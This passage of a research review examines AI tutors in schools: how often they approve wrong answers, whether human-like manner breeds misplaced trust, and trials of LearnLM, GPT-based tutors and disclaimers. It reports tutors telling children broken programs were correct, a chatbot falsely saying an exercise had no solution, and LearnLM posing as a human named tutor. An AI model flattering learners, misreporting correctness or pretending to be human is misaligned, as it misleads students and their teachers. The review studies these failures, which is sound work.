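In one reply, the tutor told a child that the blocks were now nested correctly when they were not. Another child complained to someone nearby that the tutor "says that is great" when told the program didn't work. The 61.5% may overstate how many separate mistakes the tutor missed, because one unresolved mistake could count in several replies. The share ranged from 0% to 82% across children.

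The tutor had done much better in a trial without children. An adult described one mistake at a time through a studio microphone in a quiet room, and the tutor missed mistakes in only 15.7% of the relevant replies. In the lessons, the children gave short answers, most often just "yes", and frequently interrupted. Google had also updated the model between the trial and the lessons, so the children's way of speaking may not fully explain the difference. Still, a school that tests a tutor with clear questions from an adult could badly underestimate how often it will miss mistakes in a class.

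Before the lesson, the children had watched a video explaining that the tutor could be wrong. Nine of the 23 still agreed that its answers were always correct, and only seven said they had noticed any nonsense or mistakes. Jacobs and colleagues also describe an earlier voice tutor for pupils aged 14 and 15. It gave incorrect feedback 28.6% of the time, but pupils rated its competence relatively highly. Neither result shows how the errors affected the pupils' programming.

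Text-based chatbots for adult students seem to make fewer factual errors. In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) analysed 900 conversations held between February 2025 and July 2026 with 35 chatbots, most of them for students. Teachers in higher education had set up the chatbots by writing instructions in ordinary language. The researchers used a language model to search the conversations for 29 kinds of failure, after comparing its judgments with their own on 45 conversations.

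Incorrect content appeared in 10.1% of the conversations. The Scratch tutor's 17.0% is a share of replies, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A typical conversation had seven messages, of which three or four would have come from the chatbot. If errors were spread evenly, about 3% of the chatbot's replies would have contained one. At the Scratch tutor's rate, about half of conversations this long would have contained an error.

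The teachers' chatbots made other mistakes more often than factual ones. In 53.8% of conversations they skipped a step that the teacher had required, and in 8.6% they gave away answers too early. If a chatbot explains a problem when the teacher told it to ask for the student's own attempt first, the student loses practice even if everything the chatbot says is true. The five busiest chatbots accounted for 56% of the conversations, so these percentages depend heavily on a few teachers' designs. Other tutors do better on facts. An audit of LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, found factual errors in a much smaller share of its maths messages.

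An average error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* tested seven language models on 10,836 pairs of student solutions and feedback in propositional logic, the study of how statements combine through words such as "and" and "if". The models were nearly perfect when a student's step was the best one available, but they too often approved incorrect solutions and rejected reasoning that was valid but not ideal. Such a tutor would look very accurate in a class of strong students, but it would too often tell weaker students that their wrong answers were right. Approving wrong answers was also the mistake that did the most harm in the programming course.

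A chatbot can mislead a student about the task itself. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, one exercise required students to correct faulty code. After several failed attempts, the chatbot answered that the code had no faults and that the exercise had no solution.

The statistics study allows a rough estimate of how much such error rates could lower students' scores. Learners' accuracy fell by about 35 points on problems where they met errors. If other errors did as much harm, a chatbot that was wrong on 2% of problems would lower a student's average by 0.7 points, and one that was wrong on 17% would lower it by about 6. The average loss from a very good chatbot is small, and its correct answers might easily make up for it, though a single error about a basic idea could do far more harm if the student missed it.

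### Does a human-like manner make students uncritical?

Several recent papers argue that students accept chatbots' errors because of the chatbots' human-like manner. These papers report no experiments of their own, so the strength of their argument depends on the research they cite.

Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?*, write that students often accept answers because of their "conversational, articulate and somewhat authoritative tone". They cite a relevant 2024 paper by Schaaff and Heidelmann on anthropomorphising language models in learning environments. Of the three qualities, only being conversational has much to do with seeming human, since an encyclopedia is also articulate and authoritative.

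They then argue that such trust makes students less ready to question information, citing a study by Gerlich of how virtual influencers, computer-generated characters on social media, affect consumers. They may have meant another Gerlich paper, which they cite elsewhere, in which people who relied more on AI did worse on a test of critical thinking. That paper is more relevant, but its finding is a correlation, and it concerns how much people used AI, not whether the AI seemed human.

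*Digital anthropomorphism and the psychology of trust in generative AI tutors* (2025), an opinion article, argues that human-like cues make a student feel understood, that this feeling leads to emotional trust, and that emotional trust weakens epistemic vigilance until the student depends on the chatbot. According to the article, its literature search excluded non-educational applications, but its references include studies of online grocery shopping and of service agents that deliver bad news. Another reference, a 2024 study of how human-like cues affect trust in language models, is more relevant but covers only the first part of the argument.

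The article also cites a 2024 study by Lalot and Bertram on why people trust chatbots when it warns that learners may mistake fluent answers for knowledge. In the University of Basel's *Conversing with chatbots*, Lalot says that more research is needed to find out whether broken trust affects how people later deal with a chatbot. This line of research therefore hasn't yet established what students do after a chatbot misleads them.

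The opinion article describes some of its claims as hypotheses that need testing in classrooms. One of these, supported only by anecdotes, is that students feel guilty about questioning a friendly machine. Readers who know the article only through citations in other papers may never see these reservations.

*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) says authority bias leads people to believe that a chatbot that seems knowledgeable must be correct. It cites Milgram's 1963 experiment, in which people obeyed an experimenter who told them to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. Obeying a person in the room is different from believing what a chatbot says. The paper also says anthropomorphism leads people to credit chatbots with human-like intentions or competence, citing 1994 work by Nass and colleagues. That work studied computers long before modern chatbots existed, and Reeves and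 Nass expressly distinguished social responses to machines from anthropomorphism.

The claim has better support in experiments that these papers don't rely on. Yazan and colleagues found that a warm chatbot made people agree with more wrong answers, though it had almost the same effect on agreement with right ones. But Krämer, Kühn and Horstmann (2025), in *My AI is not My (Virtual) Friend*, report that human-like cues don't always raise trust. Other features of an answer can also increase agreement. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* found that people accepted more of an AI's answers, right or wrong, when they saw its intermediate reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. In the programming course, students who believed the software's wrong marks learned less, even though the software held no conversation with them.

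A direct test would compare two versions of the statistics tutor that give the same explanations, at the same length and with the same planted errors. Only one would greet learners warmly and speak as "I". Researchers would randomly assign learners to a version, record which sources they opened and which errors they accepted, and test them a week later without the chatbot. If learners with the friendly tutor checked less, accepted more errors and then did worse on those topics, its human-like manner would be a cause of the harm. If the two groups did equally badly, making the tutor plainer would not solve the problem.

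## Whether a human-like tutor helps learning when its answers are right

A chatbot that is wrong on 2% of problems lowers a student's average by less than one point, according to the rough estimate from the statistics tutor. If a human-like manner raised that average by two points in other ways, most students would be better off with it, even if it were the only reason they missed the chatbot's errors. With an accurate chatbot, the effect of a human-like manner on learning from right answers may therefore matter more than its effect on whether students notice wrong ones.

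### The case for and the case against

Reinecke and colleagues argue that anthropomorphism may make students more motivated and help them learn, but may also lead them to trust wrong answers. Most of their evidence for the benefits comes from research on teaching materials without AI. They acknowledge this, noting that they found almost no research on how seeing a chatbot as human-like affects learning.

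Much of that evidence comes from studies of illustrations. Schneider and colleagues gave drawings human features, such as arms and legs on blood platelets. School pupils who saw moderately human-like drawings remembered more, applied what they had learned better to new problems and felt more motivated. Those who saw the most human-like drawings did no better than those who saw the least human-like ones, perhaps because the extra detail took up their attention. A meta-analysis of faces and pleasant colours in teaching materials also found benefits overall, particularly for younger students.

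These results may not apply to chatbots, because a drawing of a platelet with arms can't praise pupils, answer their questions or do their homework, and pupils don't have to decide whether to believe it. The results do suggest that a little human-likeness could help more than a lot.

Supporters of human-like tutors also hope that students will ask them more questions, but a tutor that seems more like a person might make some students ask fewer. The graduate students whom Pal and colleagues interviewed used AI heavily partly because nobody would judge them. Giving students access to a conversational tutor also doesn't ensure that they use it often. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) describes a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. Nearly every student tried it, but the median student used it in only 17% of the sessions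 in which they made errors. It raised test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly the same as Khan Academy practice without it. Human tutoring raised them by 0.32 standard deviations in a meta-analysis of 36 studies. The Khanmigo trial didn't vary how human the tutor seemed, so we don't know whether a more human-like version would have drawn more questions.

Qadir and Mumtaz warn that features that make a program more engaging can distract students from learning and encourage emotional dependence and undue deference. Deference could harm learning even when the tutor is right, because a student who accepts a correct explanation without working through it may be unable to reproduce it in an exam.

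### A robot in the room

In *Physical embodiment and anthropomorphism of AI tutors*, Ackermann, Henke and colleagues (2025) tested whether a tutor with a body helps more than one on a screen. They randomly assigned 56 students from two German secondary schools, averaging nearly 18 years old, to two versions of Betty's Brain, a program in which students learn science by teaching a character. In one version, the tutor was an on-screen robot that gave written hints. In the other, Pepper, the robot model that got its sums wrong in Hatfield, also stood in the room and used speech and gestures. Students worked for an hour and received a hint every ten minutes.

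| Group average | Tutor on screen only | Tutor also in the room | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment, first half | 1.76 | 2.06 | 0.33 |
| Enjoyment, second half | 1.59 | 1.72 | 0.13 |
| Progress in the program | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| How sociable the tutor seemed | 4.34 | 4.39 | 0.04 |

The difference in early enjoyment was statistically significant in only two of the four analyses, and there was no reliable difference in the second half. Ackermann and colleagues think the novelty of the robot wore off.

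The difference in progress was not significant, but the study could easily have missed a real effect. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.37 takes about 115 students in each group, and these groups had 29 and 27. By chance, the group with the physical robot also had more boys (81% against 59%), and boys made more progress, so the robot may not have caused the difference. Progress in the program also doesn't measure what students could do later without it.

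The more serious problem is that students found the physical robot no more human-like than the one on the screen, so the experiment can't show how a tutor's human-likeness affects learning.

The only evidence on that question is a correlation. Students who found the tutor more sociable made less progress (standardised coefficient −0.35). Ackermann and colleagues suggest that a very sociable tutor may distract students, but also that students who were already struggling may have come to see the tutor as more sociable. The second explanation is plausible because the program gave more detailed hints when students reported feelings that suggested they were losing interest. Some struggling students may therefore have received more help and liked the tutor for it.

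Research on animated tutors is older than research on robot tutors, and its results are also mixed. According to Ackermann and colleagues, a 2011 review found that most studies showed no significant difference in motivation or learning between students with and without an animated tutor. A later meta-analysis of studies from 2012 to 2019 found a small overall advantage in performance. Adding an animated tutor can change the help students receive as well as how human the program seems, so even a reliable advantage would not show that students learned more because the program seemed human.

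### Characters in a science investigation

Students' liking for human-like characters does not show whether they learn more from them. In *[AI peers] are people learning from the same standpoint* (Joo and Ko, 2025), 56 South Korean high-school students took an English assessment in the form of an online science internship. AI-generated video characters led them through an investigation of an energy-harvesting technology. A mentor called Ms. Rosie gave instructions and feedback, and two teammates, Anika and Jimmy, worked on the project. People had written the scripts in advance, so the characters could not make up facts as a chatbot might.

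On a scale from 1 to 4, the students rated the characters an average of 3.51 for trust, 3.54 for helping them learn and 3.30 for social presence, the feeling of being with someone. One student felt closer to the teammates than to the mentor because, although virtual, they were learning "from the same standpoint".

Joo and Ko conclude that trust is the foundation of social presence, which in turn makes the characters seem effective. Their statistical model is consistent with this order but can't establish it, because the students gave all their ratings during a single session of about an hour. Students who found the feedback useful may have trusted the characters for that reason. One student found it hard to feel attached to a mentor who couldn't hold a conversation, but still trusted the mentor because the feedback was practical.

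Every student saw the same characters, with no plainer version for comparison, and Joo and Ko left the results on learning for a later study. This study shows only that these students received the characters well.

### The same tutor under two labels

Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, better isolated the effect of seeing the tutor as a person by keeping the tutor the same and changing what students believed about it. Each of 27 students in introductory programming courses had two text sessions of about half an hour, in which they explained what pieces of Python code did. The students thought one tutor was human and the other an AI, but the same researcher wrote to them both times. After the first ten students, the researchers hid the label from the tutor as well, so that it could not influence the tutoring.

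| Median rating | "Human" tutor | "AI" tutor | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection with the tutor | 19 | 16 | 24 |
| Enjoyment | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Support for the student's own choices | 29 | 27 | 36 |
| Feeling competent | 10 | 10 | 12 |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for four comparisons. But the gap in connection fits the interviews, in which 11 students questioned whether an AI could really care about them. One preferred knowing that a person "has got my back". Believing the tutor was human made some students work harder, but it made others anxious about making mistakes or asking too many questions. The belief could therefore make some students more willing to ask questions and others less.

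Students felt equally competent with both tutors, but Vu and colleagues did not test what they had learned. They describe earlier research that measured performance, in which Lipnevich and Smith (2009) gave students detailed feedback on essays and said it came from either an instructor or a computer. The label made little difference to performance, although in a follow-up some students dismissed the computer's praise because they assumed it praised everyone. That research predates modern chatbots, which students may find harder to dismiss.

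Vu and colleagues also describe a Java course in which students improved their work more after feedback from an instructor than after feedback from GPT-4. The students didn't know who or what had written the feedback, so its content probably explains the difference. A 2026 meta-analysis found no significant overall difference in learning between AI and human feedback, but results varied widely across studies.

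### When the chatbot does the work

A student may learn little from a chatbot whose answers are all right because the chatbot has done the work. This can happen even if the student does not think of the chatbot as a person, just as it can when a student copies from an answer key. Whenever students do badly after using a human-like chatbot, the reason may therefore be that it did their work, rather than that it seemed human.

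The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The researchers gave nearly a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with maths. Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In autumn 2023, about 50 classes at a school in Turkey had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, the teacher explained a topic, the students practised it with their assigned help, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help.

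One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and gave answers on request. A third used GPT Tutor, which had the same interface but followed teachers' instructions to give hints step by step and withhold the answer.

| Compared with the textbook group | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base, which gave answers | 48% higher | 17% lower |
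| GPT Tutor, which gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Most students with GPT Base just asked for the answer. They did worse in the exam but thought they had learned as much as the others. Students with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the university where some of the researchers work, reports that even high-achieving students were too optimistic. Teachers therefore can't rely on students to notice when a chatbot is doing too much for them.

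The 17% drop had two causes. Students got answers rather than hints, so they didn't practise, and many of those answers were wrong. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, and students often copied its wrong answers, whereas the researchers had given GPT Tutor the correct solutions. A chatbot in late 2026 would get most of these problems right, which would reduce the harm from wrong answers. It might increase the harm from not practising, because students would have even less reason to think for themselves.

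Seeing the chatbot as a person probably does not explain the difference between the two chatbots, since students used both through the same interface. But Bastani and colleagues did not vary how human the chatbots seemed, and GPT Tutor's hints may have made it seem more like a teacher, in which case the more human-like chatbot did less harm.

FutureEd's *From the Field* places *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, in a growing body of research suggesting that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning.

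AI can also help people learn without acting as a tutor they might see as a person. In Pardos and Bhandari (2024), *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 participants practised maths with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or none. Learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% without help. The difference in gains between ChatGPT's help and the human tutors' help was not statistically significant.

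### LearnLM in five British schools

An AI tutor that poses as a person can also give hints. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a study of 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools, who used the online maths platform Eedi between May and June 2025. Pupils who got the first question of a unit wrong received either a short written hint about their mistake or a live chat with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each chat either to a human tutor, who wrote the messages, or to the LearnLM model, which drafted them for a human tutor to approve or change.

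| Share of pupils who succeeded | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later attempt in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because pupils had to answer a new kind of question without help. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so the true advantage could be zero. LearnLM's advantage of about 10 points over written hints was much more certain.

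LearnLM's answers were almost always right. The supervising tutors approved 76.4% of its 3,617 drafts after changing at most two characters, often to remove an emoji. When they later reviewed the 926 drafts they had changed, they found errors in five, about 0.1% of all drafts. In one, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. The count excludes any errors in drafts the tutors had approved unchanged. Even so, wrong answers can't have had much effect on the results.

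The trial doesn't show whether seeing the tutor as a person helped pupils learn. LearnLM was instructed to use a human name, such as Claire, and not to let pupils know it was a bot. If a pupil was rude, it could reply that they were speaking to "a real person". Pupils knew from the consent process that tutors might use AI, but a chat looked the same whether or not LearnLM was drafting the messages. Any difference between LearnLM and the human tutors is therefore unlikely to result from pupils seeing one as a machine and the other as a person.

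The comparison with written hints also does not show whether a human-like tutor helps learning. Pupils in a chat had a tutor with a name, but they could also answer questions, explain their mistake and get further help. Any of these differences could explain why they learned more.

The tutors' edits are weak evidence that pace mattered more to teachers than tone or persona. About 44% of the edits changed the pace of the conversation, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood, while 19.5% changed the tone or persona. One tutor thought that LearnLM's emojis seemed "a bit fake" and that students noticed.

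### Questions instead of explanations

Asher and colleagues came closer to finding out which kind of help works. In their online experiment, 400 American adults learned to write equations for fencing problems, such as enclosing a yard with a 10-foot gate. All of them had failed a similar problem beforehand. They attempted three practice problems, and after each attempt they received one of four kinds of feedback:

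- the correct equation alone
- the correct equation with a general explanation
- the same explanation with an account of their own error, written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash
- a chat with a Socratic tutor, also Gemini 3.5 Flash, which asked leading questions until they found the equation or ran out of turns

The Socratic tutor led participants to the right equation after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). On harder versions of the practice problems, participants with the tutor scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than those who read explanations. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit. The evidence for this benefit is only moderate (p = .048), and participants with the tutor showed no advantage on two other questions that required different skills. Participants took the test immediately, so it doesn't show how much they would have remembered later.

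Socratic tutoring took 13.3 minutes on average, compared with about 7 for the other kinds of feedback, but participants found it more interesting (by 0.38 standard deviations) and less frustrating (by 0.39). They may have enjoyed solving a problem they had got wrong, rather than interacting with something like a person. Among participants with the Socratic tutor, those who corrected more of their errors also reported more interest and less frustration. But they may have corrected more errors because they were better at maths or already enjoying themselves.

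The other groups in this experiment help explain the results from Turkey. People who saw only the correct equation did not learn significantly less than those who also read an explanation, so seeing an answer is not necessarily harmful. Everyone in this experiment had to try the problem first, whereas students with GPT Base could ask for the answer before trying, so the harm may come from skipping the attempt.

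Asher and colleagues acknowledge that the Socratic tutor differed from the explanations in several ways at once. It made participants try again, split the problem into smaller questions and responded to their answers in a friendly, conversational tone, telling one, "You're off to a great start". Some of the benefit could therefore come from this human-like manner. A simpler explanation is that participants could keep trying because the tutor withheld the answer for up to six replies.

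### A trial that could separate the causes

None of these trials shows that seeing the tutor as a person caused students to learn more or less. Bastani and colleagues, the LearnLM team, and Asher and colleagues all changed the help that students received, but did not separately vary how human the tutor seemed. A meta-analysis would not solve this, because none of the trials made that comparison.

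Researchers could extend the comparison of friendly and plain statistics tutors proposed earlier by also varying the kind of help. They would randomly assign each student to one of four versions of a tutor, all accurate. For a question about how long a 1-metre pendulum takes to swing, the versions might reply as follows:

| | Plain manner | Human-like manner |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives the solution on request** | "Use T = 2π√(L/g). With L = 1 metre, the period is about 2.0 seconds." | "I'd use T = 2π√(L/g), Dana. With L = 1 metre, I get about 2.0 seconds." |
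| **Gives only hints** | "Only one property of the pendulum affects the period. Which is it?" | "I think only one property of the pendulum matters, Dana. Which is it?" |

The replies in each row contain the same physics and are about the same length. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes a similarly structured experiment that varied a chatbot's design and its sociability separately. It measured engagement and trust, not learning. The more human-like design combined a name, a human emoji, an informal tone and changes in the speed and length of replies, so the experiment could not show which of these mattered, and a learning trial should change fewer of them at once.

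The researchers would have to check that students noticed the difference in manner. In the German study, using a physical robot did not make the tutor seem more human, and using "I" and a name might not either. Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth makes a chatbot seem more human, so a small pilot could test whether the human-like version also needs some warmth. Students could rate the tutor's intelligence and capacity for feeling after practice, when they have formed an impression of it.

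During practice, the researchers would record how often students tried a problem before asking for help, how many questions they asked and how often they requested the solution. All groups should practise for the same amount of time, with extra problems for students who finish early. Otherwise, a tutor that keeps students talking could seem better only because its students studied for longer. The main outcome would be students' scores on a test taken without the tutor several weeks later, which would include new kinds of problems. Enjoyment should be measured separately, since students who used GPT Base were satisfied with practice that left them worse prepared.

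The pattern of test scores would help to identify the cause:

- **Hints beat solutions, and manner makes no difference.** Having the work done is the problem.
- **The human-like manner lowers scores with both kinds of help.** Something about the manner itself does harm, perhaps by distracting students.
- **The human-like manner lowers scores only when solutions are available.** Students may hand over more of their work to a tutor that seems like a person, and the record of their requests would show whether they did.
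- **The human-like manner raises scores.** The hopeful half of Reinecke and colleagues' argument would then have support from an AI tutor as well as from drawings.

Such a trial would have to be large. If the tutor's manner changed scores by 0.24 standard deviations, as much as Socratic tutoring did, researchers would need about 550 students to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need about 2,200 to detect whether the effect of manner differed by that much between tutors that give solutions and tutors that give hints. If they assigned whole classes instead of individual students, they would need even more, because classmates share a teacher and tend to get similar results.

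## Reducing misplaced trust through design and teaching

The trial just described would need hundreds or thousands of students, but teachers have to decide now whether their classes will use a chatbot and on what terms.

### When to introduce the chatbot

Tiffany Li's suggestion of waiting until students have learned the basics should help those who know too little to judge an answer. It helps less when students, even those who are good at the subject, already misunderstand the same point the chatbot gets wrong.

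Singapore's Ministry of Education introduces AI gradually as children get older, with younger children learning mainly from print, according to *How will we know if AI safeguards in schools work?* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times. Teachers have to switch on the ministry's learning assistant, and can cap the number of exchanges or withhold it. The letter calls these safeguards sensible but objects that they "describe intentions rather than outcomes". In February 2026 the education minister, Desmond Lee, told parliament that the ministry had no local data on whether using AI erodes thinking skills, and was studying the question.

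A stricter option is to keep chatbots out of schools. England's education minister, Paul Waugh, said in November that schools should not use them, according to Tes's *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026).

Either policy can fail because it covers only the school day. In the Australian survey, 78% of children aged 10 to 17 had already used an AI assistant. A pupil who first uses a chatbot at home gets no practice checking its answers with a teacher's help. A teacher can delay using a chatbot for a new topic and still show the class a few of its answers, right and wrong, on a topic the pupils already know well.

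### How it should speak

England's Department for Education sets out detailed expectations about human-like design in its product safety standards, *Generative AI* (2026), updated on 19 January. The standards are mainly for companies that supply software to schools. Under them, developers should not create products that imply "emotions, consciousness or personhood, agency or identity". Products should avoid statements such as "I think", as well as names, avatars and characters that give an impression of personhood. They should instead describe their function, for example "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data". The standards allow exceptions for role play that has a teaching purpose and a time limit, such as practising a language.

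The LearnLM tutor in the British trial would not have met these expectations, because it posed as a person. Its pupils still did at least as well, on average, as those with human tutors, but nobody tested a version without the persona.

In *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*, Phillipson announced the update and justified it by arguing that AI can foster "unhealthy levels of trust and disclosure" in children when it mimics people's social cues. The experiments on warmth give this some support, because a warm chatbot made adults agree with more wrong answers. They do not show that the word "I" has the same effect.

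Hills and Henkel (2026) question that part of the rule in *Should an AI tutor for kids say "I"?*, a podcast for educators. They discuss an experiment with 1,530 American adults and a simulated chatbot, reported by Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*. The chatbot replied either in text alone or in text and speech, and it called itself either "I" or "The system". According to Hills and Henkel, the pronoun made no difference to how human-like or trustworthy the chatbot seemed, but a voice made it seem more human. A designer who removes "I" and adds a lifelike voice may therefore make the tutor seem more human.

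The participants were adults, and rating something as trustworthy is not the same as accepting a wrong answer from it, so the pronoun could still matter to a seven-year-old. But the rule also has a drawback, because sentences about "the system" can be hard for a young child to follow. For Henkel's own maths tutor, Rori, the developers concentrated instead on keeping conversations focused on maths and passing worrying messages to an adult.

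Designers probably can't remove everything human-like from a chatbot. For *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 Americans to rewrite chatbot replies to seem less human. The researchers showed each of 700 examples to two people, and at least one of the two found something human-like in about 80% of the examples.

| What the reply suggested | Share of examples |
|---|---|
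| Feelings or opinions | 46% |
| Social skills | 42% |
| Cognitive abilities | 40% |
| A sense of self | 38% |
| Physical actions | 18% |

Making even a short chatbot reply less human-like may take several changes. For example, removing the human-like elements from "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?" might mean cutting the first person, the empathy and the question about the user, which would leave nothing. Cheng and colleagues also found that, of 11 papers that proposed changes to a chatbot's output, only five tested whether the changes made it seem less human.

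Some participants even found "maybe" and "Confidence: 100%" human-like, because such phrases suggest that the chatbot can judge how likely it is to be right. This makes the English standards harder to apply, since they also tell developers to avoid "absolute, or unjustified confidence". A teacher who is mainly worried about wrong answers should prefer a chatbot that signals when an answer is uncertain, even if this makes it seem more human.

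Flattery is easier to give up. The standards list "sycophancy and flattery" among manipulative strategies. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices rated statements about a problem before and after working on it with a chatbot. More of their wrong beliefs became neutral or correct with the less sycophantic of two chatbots (p = .005). The test counted 576 pairs of ratings separately although each person supplied several, so the result is less certain than the p-value indicates. Still, a chatbot that agrees with a student's mistake has given a wrong answer. Disagreeing without explanation may discourage some students, so the chatbot should give its reasons.

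### What it should signal about reliability

Designers could try to make a chatbot's manner more informative about its answers. Li and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in their 2026 study of science and maths learners. One chatbot gave shorter replies, and another always expressed uncertainty. Like their earlier study, this was a quasi-experiment.

Shorter replies helped learners detect errors involving logical fallacies but did not lead them to use other resources more. Readers can catch a faulty inference by reading closely, without consulting other resources, and a short reply gives them less to read. A wrong date or formula, however, may look right until the reader checks another source. Short replies may also leave out a step that a beginner needs.

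A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer of its incorrect responses, but it had mixed effects on what they learned. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make its expressions of uncertainty more credible and keep learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

Signal detection theory suggests why constant doubt is a weak remedy. A warning on every answer doesn't help a student identify the wrong ones, so it is likely to change bias more than sensitivity. Student A in the earlier example accepted 94% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones. If constant doubt lowered A's acceptance of wrong answers to 50% and sensitivity stayed the same, A would accept only about 81% of right answers. With a chatbot that is right 98% of the time, for every 200 answers A would accept one fewer wrong answer and reject about 25 more right ones.

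A chatbot's expressions of doubt would be far more useful if they appeared mainly on answers that were likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and expresses doubt about 15 of the wrong answers and 49 of the right ones. A student who checked only those 64 answers would cover three quarters of the errors, leaving five among the other 936 answers. These numbers are invented, and a real chatbot may be much worse at flagging its own mistakes. If it expresses doubt in the wrong places, students may take its confident errors for facts.

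A general warning is easier to add. Bo, Kumar and colleagues, in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, tested one in a Canadian university course on databases in March and April 2024. The 199 students first answered a hard question alone and could then revise their answer with the help of a tutor built on GPT-4. For some of them, the tutor ended its replies with a disclaimer, such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

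The tutor often handled the question badly. After using it, students' scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answer rose by 0.94 on a seven-point scale.

| | With disclaimers | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score (out of 1) | −0.05 | −0.14 | .06 |
| Answer options changed | 1.04 | 1.26 | .19 |
| Words per message to the tutor | 26 | 22 | .03 |

Bo and colleagues conclude that disclaimers made students less susceptible to the tutor's errors, and recommend disclaimers as a low-effort measure. The difference in scores is about a quarter of a standard deviation and falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, so the benefit is promising but not established. Because the tutor was so often unhelpful on this question, we can't tell from the experiment whether disclaimers also discourage students from following good advice. Bo and colleagues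 add that the effect may wear off as students get used to the message.

The same experiment tested the effect of telling students what the tutor was for. Before using it, one group read the full instructions the researchers had given the tutor, another read a short summary of its goals and restrictions, and a third read an unrelated text. Neither disclosure improved scores. Students who had read the full instructions gained less confidence than those who had read the unrelated text, and more of them put the question in their own words instead of pasting it in.

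Disclosures also had drawbacks. They raised students' expectations of the tutor's helpfulness by 0.36 points, compared with 0.03 for the unrelated text, and students were more disappointed later (a fall of 1.28 points, compared with 0.83). One student who had read the instructions got the tutor to break them by writing code.

Some students based their trust in the chatbot on the teacher. One wrote that without a guarantee from the professor, "I would not trust its output". Another wanted any mistakes to be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me". A teacher who recommends a chatbot therefore gives students a reason to trust it, and could also tell them what it gets wrong in the subject and who will lose marks for its mistakes.

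A less common signal is to show several answers at once, since a language model can give ten different answers to the same question, whereas a person gives one. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, expected that seeing this variation would make people trust the model more appropriately and see it as less human. Their 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, saw one answer from GPT-4, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted, and completed questionnaires on trust, human-likeness and effort. The number of answers had no significant effect on any of these measures, though 19 people is too small a sample to rule out an effect.

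The interviews show that seeing several answers to the same question can reduce misplaced trust or reinforce it. One participant was inclined to trust a single answer, but on seeing ten that disagreed thought, "okay, it has no idea what it's talking about". Another took the differences as a sign of wide knowledge, and others thought they made the model seem more human, since people also vary their answers. When the answers agreed, one participant said, "I wouldn't even check Google."

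Agreement among answers can mislead, as one of the study's questions shows. It asked which of three girls has an elder brother. Keira has a brother but is the eldest child in her family. Clarissa has a brother and is the youngest in hers. Olive is also the youngest, but she has a sister. The right answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers began by naming Keira, so a student who went with the majority would have been wrong. Current models rarely fail such puzzles, but a model can still repeat a mistake, and reading ten answers takes time that the student could spend on a textbook.

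### Reminding students that it is a machine

Belosevic and Buschmeier, in *Linguistic-Based Reflection on Trust Calibration*, propose a second program that works alongside the chatbot as a learning assistant. It would remind university students that chatbots are "merely next-word predictors" and do not generally deserve the kind of trust we place in people. Some theory supports this idea. If people see a person in a chatbot because knowledge about people comes to mind first, a timely reminder could bring other knowledge to mind.

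Reminding older students that a chatbot is a machine may not help, because few of them have forgotten. Most of the students in Münster already called ChatGPT a tool or an assistant, and Reeves and Nass would expect them to respond to it socially anyway. A reminder could even increase misplaced trust among students who believe a chatbot *because* it is a machine, like the physics students who drew an all-knowing computer. The wording in the English standards, "This system generates suggestions from curriculum data", might reassure them more than "I think" would.

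Calling a chatbot a "next-word predictor" describes how it produces text but gives students little idea of how often the text is right. A student who has seen a chatbot solve every problem on a worksheet may conclude that the description is out of date and stop listening to warnings that still matter.

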